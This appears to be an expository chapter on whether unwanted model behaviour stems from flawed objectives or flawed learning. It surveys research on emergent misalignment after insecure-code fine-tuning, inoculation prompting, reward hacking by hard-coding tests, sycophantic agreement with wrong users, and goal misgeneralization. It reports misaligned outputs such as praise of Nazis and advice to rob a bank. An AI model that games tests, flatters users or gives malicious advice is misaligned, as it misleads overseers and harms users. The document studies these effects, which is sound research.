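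Once the network has learned this trick, only the choice of 33 still trains it to look ahead, and that choice provides a weak training signal for the backward method. The method combines several steps, and one wrong step usually ruins the answer, so getting only some of them right usually doesn't improve the prediction. With 10 candidate operations for each of 5 steps, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations to search.

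Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 examples until the networks fitted the training data perfectly, then tested them on new graphs with the same number and length of paths. With d paths, accuracy was about 1/d, the same as choosing a path at random. The result was the same for transformers, the usual architecture for language models, and for Mamba, another architecture. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

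Two changes to the training support their explanation. Networks trained to write the path backwards, starting at the goal, could solve the task even when they were small and trained from scratch. When the researchers hid the correct earlier tokens, the networks solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases they could no longer fit even the training data.

A perfect next-token predictor would always choose 33, so the objective favours the right answer and this is a learning failure. Distribution shift is not the cause either. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that networks of this type can represent a solution, but that whether they can learn one through teacher forcing is an open question. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation, because it persists with plenty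 of data. In Bottou and Bousquet's division of errors, however, the shortfall would count as estimation error, which more data normally reduces, because the networks had fitted their training examples perfectly.

The successful repairs are also surprising for a learning failure, because several of them change the objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) added the task of predicting the order of upcoming tokens, and reached perfect accuracy on graphs with five paths. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had the network also predict its own next internal state, and solved close to 100% of cases on every kind of graph it tested. The original objective was correct in that its best solution was the one the designers wanted, but it was a poor tool for producing that solution. This fits Turner's comparison of a loss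 function to a chisel.

The task is artificial, and it is unclear how often ordinary text causes the same problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest it could affect story-writing, since an author may need to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it in the text. They did not test this.

### Equal loss, different models

In the path-finding task, the objective gives the right answer a better score. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, study cases where the objective favors no answer. They trained a small transformer on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model prompts that already broke the second rule, such as bbaab. The model could still follow the first rule by adding one a.

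The training distribution does not determine what should follow bbaab. The probability of a continuation is

p(continuation | prompt) = p(prompt and continuation) / p(prompt)

and both terms on the right are zero. Two models can therefore match the training distribution exactly and continue the prompt in opposite ways. To demonstrate this, Reizinger and colleagues gave two further models extra training on rule-breaking prompts, with continuations that made the numbers of a's and b's either equal or unequal.

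| Extra training on rule-breaking prompts | Loss on ordinary strings | Continuations with equal numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are nearly the same, but the behaviour is completely different. In refinement terms, the original objective is a partial specification, and the extra training selects different extensions of it. The model without extra training satisfied the first rule 43.7% of the time, which must come from its inductive bias. If the designers wanted equal numbers, the other 56.3% of cases are specification failures, because the objective did not require equal numbers.

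Real text is so varied that few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. But Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for very rare prompts, since with any tolerance on the average loss, a model can behave badly on them and still stay within it.

Models can also differ in ways that don't show up in their predictions. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. They used artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they could tell when a network was close to the lowest possible loss. Then they measured how useful each network was for other tasks, by training it further or by training a simple classifier on its internal activity.

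Networks with nearly the same loss differed in how well they performed on other tasks. Their performance on those tasks kept improving after the loss had stopped falling, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. Ordinary training also produced better networks than a method designed to keep the loss low while making performance on other tasks worse. Among networks with equal loss, those that performed better on other tasks tended to be "flatter", meaning that small changes to their parameters increased the loss less. Liu and colleagues prove that a standard training algorithm favours flatter solutions.

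Any objective that depends only on a network's probabilities gives the same score to two networks whose probabilities match on every input, however much text it covers. Refinement doesn't separate them either, because it depends only on what programs do, not how they do it. So if designers want a model that is easy to train further, the pretraining objective does not express that goal.

Larger experiments suggest that ordinary pretraining is less erratic than these examples might imply. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. Training went similarly in most runs, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' predictions became more alike across seeds late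 in training, while smaller models' predictions did not. Predictions were more alike for frequent words than for rare ones.

Loss can also predict ability well. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with different methods of stretching limited data, all fell on a single curve relating loss to performance on other tasks. However, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found in *LLMs on the Line* (2025) that the shape of this relationship depends on the pretraining data, and that model size and architecture usually matter little.

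The relationship between loss on held-out text and performance on other tasks can break down when a model trains for a long time on the same data. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports models that kept improving on other tasks while their loss on held-out text rose. For example, suppose that on a multiple-choice question the loss is 2.0 on the right answer and 2.5 on the wrong one, and later rises to 3.0 and 4.0. The model now predicts both answers less well, but it prefers the right one more strongly.

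None of this contradicts Reizinger and colleagues. Benchmarks mostly average over familiar kinds of question, so models can get similar scores and still respond differently to unusual prompts.

### Does changing the data change the objective?

Much of what people write about AI describes systems that deceive their makers or seek power. A model that predicts such text well might behave the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model. One used ordinary data, and another used data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

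They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to check whether the effects would generalise.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
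| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the documents about aligned AI persisted after all four models received the same training in following instructions and behaving safely. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time in covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points.

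The test only shows which of two written options a model predicts an AI assistant would choose. The model may act differently in a long task with real tools.

All four models had the same loss formula. If the written objective is the formula alone, they had the same objective and only their learning differed. If it is the average loss over the training distribution, each model had a different objective.

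Comparing pretraining with CoinRun helps decide between these views. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels greatly improved the agents, much as 1% of extra documents did here. But CoinRun's reward code was already correct on the new levels, so the designers only had to supply the situations. In pretraining, the documents also determine which choice training encourages. With the same formula, training on documents about misaligned AI encourages the opposite choice. Changing the pretraining data therefore changes the objective in a way that changing CoinRun's levels did not.

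A change of objective doesn't explain the whole result, so how the models generalised must have mattered too. If the models had simply reproduced the mix of behaviour in their data, documents about misaligned AI should have raised the rate of misaligned choices in the other scenarios above 40%, just as documents about aligned AI lowered it, but they had no effect there. Even the model trained on little text about AI made misaligned choices 22% of the time in those scenarios.

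### Can the right data solve inner alignment?

The online essay *The Best Way to Align an LLM* argues that pretraining on chosen data may have largely solved inner alignment. Developers would include many labelled examples of good and bad behaviour in that data, then prompt the finished model for good behaviour.

The essay mainly argues by contrasting pretraining with reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that gets a high rating. If the rater overrates some bad behaviour, training is likely to find and reinforce it, so a small flaw in the ratings can have a large effect. Pretraining involves no such search. If 99% of the examples are good, a capable model should behave well about 99% of the time in similar situations. Developers could trace the remaining failures to particular documents, edit them and train again. Inner alignment would then become a problem of preparing data,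 which the essay accepts is a large job but one that developers already understand fairly well.

Pretraining has an advantage over reinforcement learning, since a fixed collection of text gives a model no rater to exploit. But a model does not always reproduce its data. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can make errors that its training text does not contain, and the path-finding networks failed on the same distribution they were trained on.

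The essay also suggests combining several AI systems, for example by majority vote, if each is only 90% reliable. Three such systems would reach the right majority decision 97.2% of the time if their mistakes were independent. If they share a weakness, the vote could be no better than a single system. Copies trained on the same data may well share weaknesses, as the ResNet-50 copies did on pixelated images.

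A more basic difficulty arises in situations unlike those in the training data. The essay concedes in its last footnote that a model might have a different goal from the one its examples express, yet behave the same way throughout the training distribution. It adds that the examples may not define any correct behaviour in sufficiently new situations. It responds that no machine learning method fully solves this problem, and that more capable models have tended to handle new situations better.

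That is a reasonable defence of pretraining as a method, but it leaves open the problem "inner alignment" was meant to describe. Better data can rule out a particular confusion, such as the one between doors and red things in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, if someone thinks to include a blue door in the training data.

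## When fine-tuning teaches an unwanted trait, what is at fault?

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a language model on a smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt x with a response y for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward. It lowers the average of −ln p(y | x), the pretraining loss applied only to the response. In several experiments, models learned something much broader than their examples showed, or even the opposite. These results make it harder to say whether the written objective was sound, even though developers can read every example.

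### From insecure code to malicious advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on requests for Python code, paired with responses that contained security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the responses did not warn them about it. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

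Betley and colleagues also made two control datasets. One had the same requests with secure code, and the other had the same insecure code, but with users asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the assistant's behaviour makes sense without assuming malice. It also varies by model, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

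The insecure-code dataset is a partial specification, because it doesn't specify how to answer a question about making money. As with the program that was meant to return |x|, the kind of failure depends on how we extend the specification. The following two extensions both fit every training example. The first is "answer as whoever wrote these responses would". Someone who secretly plants security holes might well recommend fraud, so the model meets this objective when it does the same, and the specification is at fault. The second is "write code like this, and answer everything else as before". The model doesn't meet this objective when it recommends fraud, so the learning is at fault.

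### Why the broad trait comes more easily

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, it suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned, so the effect isn't just the loss of safety training.

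Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning, then raised or lowered the activity of each one. The most influential feature corresponded to a "toxic persona". Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

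Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did something similar with four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Amplifying a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

So fine-tuning may be strengthening a character the model already learned in pretraining. Strengthening it would make all the bad examples more likely at once, which could be easier than learning a rule that applies only to code. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that broad and narrow misalignment have different internal representations and that models learn the broad one by default during fine-tuning.

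### Asking for the unwanted trait

In October 2025, two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) described a simple way to reduce such effects. Developers keep the responses in their dataset unchanged but add an instruction to each prompt asking the model to show the unwanted trait. They train the model on these examples, then use it without the instruction.

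In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They added a different instruction in each run, then tested the models using a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before a conversation) to ask only for helpful and concise answers.

| Instruction added in training | Capitalised English | Ordinary Spanish |
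| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

With the neutral instruction, the model mostly learned both traits and answered in capitalised Spanish. With each of the other two instructions, it mostly learned only the trait the instruction didn't mention, although no training example showed that trait alone.

Tan and colleagues then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. The model gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but it still wrote insecure code without the instruction. A model can therefore learn the narrow trait without the broad one. An instruction that described the hidden errors in the code also reduced misaligned answers, but a similar instruction that didn't mention the errors did not.

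Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. In one, the training examples were programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer, and the added instruction asked for code that would fail on all other inputs. The model wrote more correct programs and fewer hard-coded ones than a model trained without the instruction. In another task, users proposed answers to arithmetic problems and the assistant praised them before working through the solution. The users were always right in training, but the trained model also agreed with users who were wrong. Most instructions stating that the user was correct reduced this, but small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

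Wichers and colleagues also give a rough formula for the effect. Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows a trait in context C. M₀ is the original model, C₀ is the ordinary context, C_s is the context with the added instruction, and T* is how strongly the training examples show the trait. If training brings the model fully up to T* in C_s, and a fraction k of that change carries over to C₀, then

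change in T in ordinary use = k (T* − T(M₀, C_s))

Suppose that 90% of the examples show the trait, the original model shows it 5% of the time in ordinary use, and k = 0.8. A weak instruction that raises the original model's rate to 30% leaves 60 percentage points to learn. Training then adds 0.8 × 60 = 48 points to the rate in ordinary use, bringing it to 53%. A strong instruction that raises the original model's rate to 85% leaves only 5 points to learn, so the rate in ordinary use rises to just 9%. Training has little to change if the instruction already produces the trait. In three of the four tasks and a variant of the coding task, instructions that brought out the trait more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

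The method can also suppress traits that designers want. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on responses that were both playful and empathetic, asking the model to be playful during training suppressed the empathy too. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the model had less empathy left to learn.

### Is the instruction part of the objective?

If the written objective is only the collection of responses, the runs with and without the instruction had the same objective, and the difference between the models came entirely from learning. But the loss is −ln p(y | x), and the instruction is part of x. It seems more accurate to say that the objective changed. As contracts, the two objectives are

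S_plain = [instruction absent, response shows the trait]

S_inoc = [instruction present, response shows the trait]

S_plain is wrong about ordinary use because it requires the unwanted trait there. S_inoc requires nothing in ordinary use, so inoculation replaces a wrong specification with a partial one. Inoculation works because the model tends to keep its old behaviour where the new examples don't apply. S_inoc does not guarantee that the model will keep it, so R ⋢ S_inoc even when the resulting model does what its designers want.

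Designers usually repair a specification failure by bringing S closer to R. Wichers and colleagues instead change the training prompts to ones on which S and R agree. For example, someone who asks for code that passes only one test wants hard-coded answers. This reasoning fits the "evil assistant" instruction less well, since most designers don't want an assistant that becomes evil on request.

Tan and colleagues think the classroom requests in Betley's control dataset work as a kind of inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by adding a classroom setting to the unrelated questions. GPT-4.1 trained on the control dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the classroom setting and almost never without it. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

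Counting the instruction as part of the objective does not tell us which other prompts will trigger the trait. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model trained with the "evil assistant" instruction. Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result by telling such a model to be truth-seeking. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the signal and found that whether the trait appeared depended more on the word than on its meaning, since even negated instructions often triggered it.

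*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the trait when they produce internal activity closer to that of the training context, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity of wording. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found a related pattern in 120 fine-tuned models covering four traits and 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal activity from its default. Traits learned under more distant prompts stayed more closely tied to those prompts, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models they fine-tuned.

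### Honest code after thoughts of cheating

The insecure-code examples contain obviously bad responses. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce bad behaviour by training on good responses. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, while a "hack" would pass it by treating its input as a special case.

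They first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it produced hacks 28% of the time. They then generated up to ten attempts at each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked the rest by hand. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning and an honest program. Finally, they removed the instruction that encouraged hacking and fine-tuned the model on these examples.

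The model then hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When Azarbal and colleagues trained on honest examples but kept the instruction, hacking decreased. They also trained other models on the examples from GPT-4o-mini. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1, which had hacked often to begin with, but removing the instruction always led to more hacking than keeping it.

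Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model considered a workaround for the incorrect tests but decided to write the correct program first. Removing the instruction made such thoughts part of the normal response to a coding problem. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not tested it directly by training a model on the programs without the reasoning.

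### Two meanings of good data

In one of Shah's definitions, a learning failure is a bad result from good feedback. Whether an unwanted trait counts as a learning failure under this definition depends on what makes a training example good. We could judge only the final response, as Azarbal and colleagues did when they removed hacks, or also require that the model produced it for good reasons. The table applies both standards.

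| Training examples | Unwanted result | Good responses are enough | Good reasons are also required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code that nobody requested | malicious advice | specification | specification |
| Insecure code for a class | malicious answers in classroom settings | specification | learning |
| Insecure code after the "evil assistant" instruction | malicious answers under some other prompts | specification | learning, if obedience is a good reason |
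| Praise for users who are right | agreement with users who are wrong | learning | unclear |
| Honest code after thoughts of hacking | more hacking | learning | specification |

Considering the reasons for a response can change the verdict in either direction. The classroom request gives an innocent reason for writing insecure code, which makes those examples look better. The reasoning about hacks makes the honest programs look worse. In the arithmetic examples, the responses don't show whether the assistant praises users because they are right or because it praises everyone.

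Under refinement, the honest programs are a more complicated case. Suppose the written objective is to imitate the whole example, including the reasoning. A perfect imitator would sometimes think about hacking but never hack. So if the designers object to the thoughts as well as the hacks, both the specification and the learning failed.

The requirement for good reasons is harder to apply, because written reasoning may not reflect how the model produced its answer. But there is some evidence that the reasons in training data matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to. With that instruction, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.3% of the time if the training examples contained only the answers, and 3.1% if they also contained the reasoning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*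 (2026) also found that training on the reason for a behaviour can make it generalise better than training on examples of the behaviour alone.

### Underspecified data or bad learning?

The data may be at fault because it leaves too much unspecified. The insecure-code examples do not show how the assistant should answer ordinary questions, and the arithmetic examples never include a user who is wrong. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and removed the misalignment they measured by fine-tuning it on about 200 benign examples. By Ngo's causal test, the success of such a small correction suggests that the specification was at fault.

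But the missing requirements don't explain why the model became malicious. Before fine-tuning, it answered ordinary questions well, and nothing in the new examples required it to stop. Inoculated models show that it could have learned to write insecure code while still answering those questions well.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the learner matters. They fine-tuned a model on an unwanted trait under a playful system prompt and measured how much more often the trait appeared under that prompt than under others. They then repeated this with a model they had first trained to respond to web text under the playful prompt as it would with no system prompt.

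| Trait | Gap without the earlier training (points) | Gap with it (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioning goblins | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Hacking tests | 18.5 | −0.1 |

The examples of the trait and their system prompt were the same in both runs, but the earlier training made the trait spread more widely. If the written objective is only the final set of examples, that difference must come from the learner, but if it includes everything the developers trained the model on, the two runs also had different objectives.

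As Azarbal and colleagues point out, underspecification explains the honest-code experiment less well, because the new problems were of the same kind as the training problems. Even if 146 examples were too few, the resulting error would still be a learning failure if the objective is average loss over all such problems. Judged by its responses alone, this dataset gives the clearest learning failure of the group.

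Emergent misalignment seems better described as a problem of underspecified data, but adding data only partly fixes it. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed 10% ordinary helpful conversations into the insecure-code dataset, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code.

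## Is a prompt with examples a specification?

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt contains three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, a capable model usually continues with the French for the fourth. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it has to infer the task from the prompt, and it retains nothing from the examples when a new conversation begins.

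There are now two written objectives, the loss on text that developers used to train the model and the prompt that the user wrote much later to get one particular task done. By attaching the prompt to the model, the user has also produced a second system, which works like a small translation program.

The two objectives can conflict. If the three translations contain careless mistakes, an accurate model of text should predict another mistake, but the user presumably wants a correct translation.

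### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues found a failure of in-context learning in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the value of each unknown, then giving the answer. The prompt contained ten worked dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. In one, the user asks for q + f. The computer asks for q and gets 1, asks for f and gets 8, and answers 9.

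The researchers then gave Gopher expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns. They used 100 randomly generated prompts for each number and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer. It generalised correctly to one and three unknowns. With no unknowns, it produced a redundant question. When the user asked for 6 + 2, Gopher output "What's 6?", and after the user answered 6, it output 8.

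Gopher could do the sum, so Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal after correct feedback. The unintended goal was to ask at least one question before answering. Gopher also made ordinary capability errors. In a dialogue with one unknown, it evaluated 6 + u as −4 after the user had said u was −4.

### Why ten examples settled nothing

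We can treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model starts with some odds between possible rules and updates them on the examples. Two rules matter here. One is "ask for each unknown, then answer". The other is "ask for each unknown, but always ask at least once". Bayes' rule gives

odds after the examples = odds before × P(examples | ask at least once) / P(examples | ask for each unknown)

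Suppose pretraining left the rule "ask at least once" three times as plausible as its rival. Both rules predict each of the ten dialogues equally well, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. Ten thousand more dialogues with two unknowns would not change them either.

A single dialogue with no unknowns would be enough to decide between the two rules. Suppose the computer answers immediately, which has a probability of 0.99 under "ask for each unknown" and 0.01 under "ask at least once". The odds of 3 to 1 for "ask at least once" would then become 3 × 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.03, or about 33 to 1 in favour of the intended rule. Dialogues with one or three unknowns would not help, because the two rules agree there. They would only be evidence against another rule, "always ask two questions", which also fits all ten examples but which Gopher did not follow.

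However, the prompt also contained a written instruction, which described a computer that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asks for the values of any unknowns, and gives the answer when it has all the values. Such a computer would answer 6 + 2 at once, so the instruction should have moved the odds towards the intended rule. If it favoured that rule by a factor of 10, the odds against the rule would have had to start at 30 to 1 to end at 3 to 1. Either Gopher initially assigned a high probability to such dialogues opening with a question, or the instruction had little effect on its output compared with the ten examples, which all opened with one.

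The kind of failure depends on which of these texts we count as the written objective.

| Written objective | What it requires for 6 + 2 | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ten examples | nothing | specification |
| The examples and the instruction | the answer 8, with no question | learning |
| The pretraining loss | whatever usually follows such a prompt | unclear |

The examples alone are a partial specification. The instruction correctly extends it to expressions without unknowns, so the designers did write down what they wanted. The last row is unclear because almost no real documents resemble this prompt.

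### When missing the objective serves the intent

The Bayesian account does not say where the starting odds come from. If they reflect how common each task was in pretraining, a model should be unable to learn a task that pretraining never included. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem simple enough that they could calculate the best possible predictions.

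They trained transformers from scratch on sequences of up to 16 examples. Each sequence came from one task, defined by a hidden list of eight weights w. In each example, the output was

y = w · x + noise

and the transformer had to predict y from x and the earlier examples. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training, then tested the transformers on those tasks and on new ones.

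Two predictors serve as standards. The first averages the values of w from the training tasks only, weighting each by how likely it is to have produced the examples. No predictor can have a lower average loss on the training tasks. The second is ridge regression, which fits w to the examples while pulling it slightly towards zero. It is the best predictor when w is drawn from a normal distribution, as it is in the new tasks.

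The difference is easy to see when w is a single number. Suppose training included only w = 1 and w = 3. The prompt gives the outputs for x = 1 and x = 2, which happen to contain no noise, and the task is to predict the output at x = 3. The predictions below assume the same noise level as in the experiment.

| Task | Right answer | Average over training tasks | Ridge regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
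| w = 3, in training | 9 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| w = 5, new | 15 | 9.0 | 14.3 |

The first predictor is slightly more accurate than ridge regression on the familiar task, but it is limited to a known set of values. Ridge regression nearly solves the new task.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they began to resemble ridge regression. Just below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the transformers more specialised. Above it, the extra training brought them closer to ridge regression, and they solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does, but their training loss was higher than the first predictor's would have been.

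If the designers want a system that can learn any task of this kind, their written objective is wrong, because it rewards specialising in the training tasks. A transformer trained on few tasks meets that objective without doing what the designers want, which is a specification failure. With many training tasks, the transformer does what they want but falls short of the objective. The heater that stayed at 20 degrees also gave its designers what they wanted by missing a bad specification, but that was luck, whereas the transformer's inductive bias consistently led it to fall short in a useful way.

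Stronger learners can lose this advantage. Making a small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, so it needed more varied tasks to generalise. Penalising large parameters lowered the threshold but also worsened performance.

The shortfall counts as a failure to meet the objective only if the tolerance is strict. As the number of training tasks grows, the two predictors become more alike, and the gap between their training losses shrinks. With a looser tolerance, ridge regression also meets the written objective, and of the two predictors, the inductive bias selects the one the designers prefer.

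### Why models switch strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice between the two predictors as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The "memorizing" predictor, which knows the training tasks, has a lower training loss. The "generalizing" one is simpler, because it does not have to store them. In their model, the log odds that a transformer will memorise are

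γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, C is the penalty for its extra complexity, and γ and α are constants. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs.

Suppose that α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.1 and C = 20. After 10,000 steps, the log odds are 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, so the transformer generalises. The log odds reach zero at 40,000 steps and +10 at 90,000, where the transformer memorises. Adding tasks reduces the advantage in loss and increases the complexity. If γΔL falls to 0.05 and C rises to 40, the switch comes at 640,000 steps, 16 times as late.

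Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression and two other kinds of problem. With three constants fitted for each setting, it closely predicted the transformers' outputs, explaining 97% of the variation on average in linear regression. With a moderate number of tasks, transformers did learn to handle new tasks and later lost that ability. Designers who kept training in such a case would see the loss improve while the system moved away from what they wanted.

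The two groups disagree about what happens with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that above their threshold, longer training kept bringing transformers closer to ridge regression, even when they trained small ones for two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the distance from the memorising predictor matters too. In their experiments, the transformers approached both predictors but approached the memorising one faster, so they might eventually switch to it. They also accept that the time to the switch could grow without limit when the two predictors are nearly the same. Neither group's runs were long enough to rule out a later switch.

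A single model can also use both strategies. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found that the internal activity of small transformers on familiar tasks was close to a weighted mixture of vectors, one for each training task. The weights approximated the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks. On new tasks, the transformers relied on directions almost at right angles to those vectors, which appeared only when training had included enough different tasks. Designers may therefore learn little about how a model handles new tasks from its good performance on familiar ones.

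A threshold is hard to apply to language models because nobody has a clear way to divide a collection of text into tasks and count them, a problem Raventós and colleagues raise themselves. For a given prompt, we usually don't know whether a language model is recalling a task or learning it.

### Is there a learning algorithm inside the model?

A transformer that fits w to the examples in its prompt seems to be running a learning algorithm while its own parameters stay fixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this algorithm is gradient descent, the method of small corrections that developers use to train the network.

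Suppose that y = wx and the initial guess is w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error over N examples changes the guess to

w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

where η is the size of the step. The prediction for a new input x is then

wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

Attention, the main operation in a transformer, can compute this sum. An attention layer compares the current token with each earlier one, then adds up information from the earlier tokens, weighted by the comparisons. Here the comparisons are the products xᵢx and the information is the outputs yᵢ. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and η = 0.4, the layer computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, the correct output for w = 2.

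This shows only that a layer could do gradient descent, but von Oswald and colleagues also trained one to see what it would learn. The trained layer's loss was identical to that of one gradient step, and its parameters matched those of their construction after accounting for equivalent scalings. The layer was simpler than those in language models because it left out softmax, the step that turns the comparisons into proportions.

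Von Oswald and colleagues call such transformers mesa-optimizers, a term from Hubinger and colleagues. If that is right, the split applies again inside the model, where the objective is the squared error on the prompt's examples. The examples might not capture what the user wants, which would be a specification failure, or the inner algorithm might fail to fit them, which would be a learning failure. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search guided by an objective that the network explicitly represents. A single gradient step from zero reduces to a weighted sum, which can be computed without storing an objective or comparing candidates. Although the step is a learning algorithm, it is therefore a weak example of a mesa-optimizer.

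Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, also question whether ordinary language models work this way. They object that the supporting experiments train models specifically for in-context learning, whereas language models acquire it from predicting text, and that the hand-built parameters have properties that real language models lack. They also found that in-context learning and gradient descent differ in how sensitive they are to the order of the examples. The sum above is the same in any order. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

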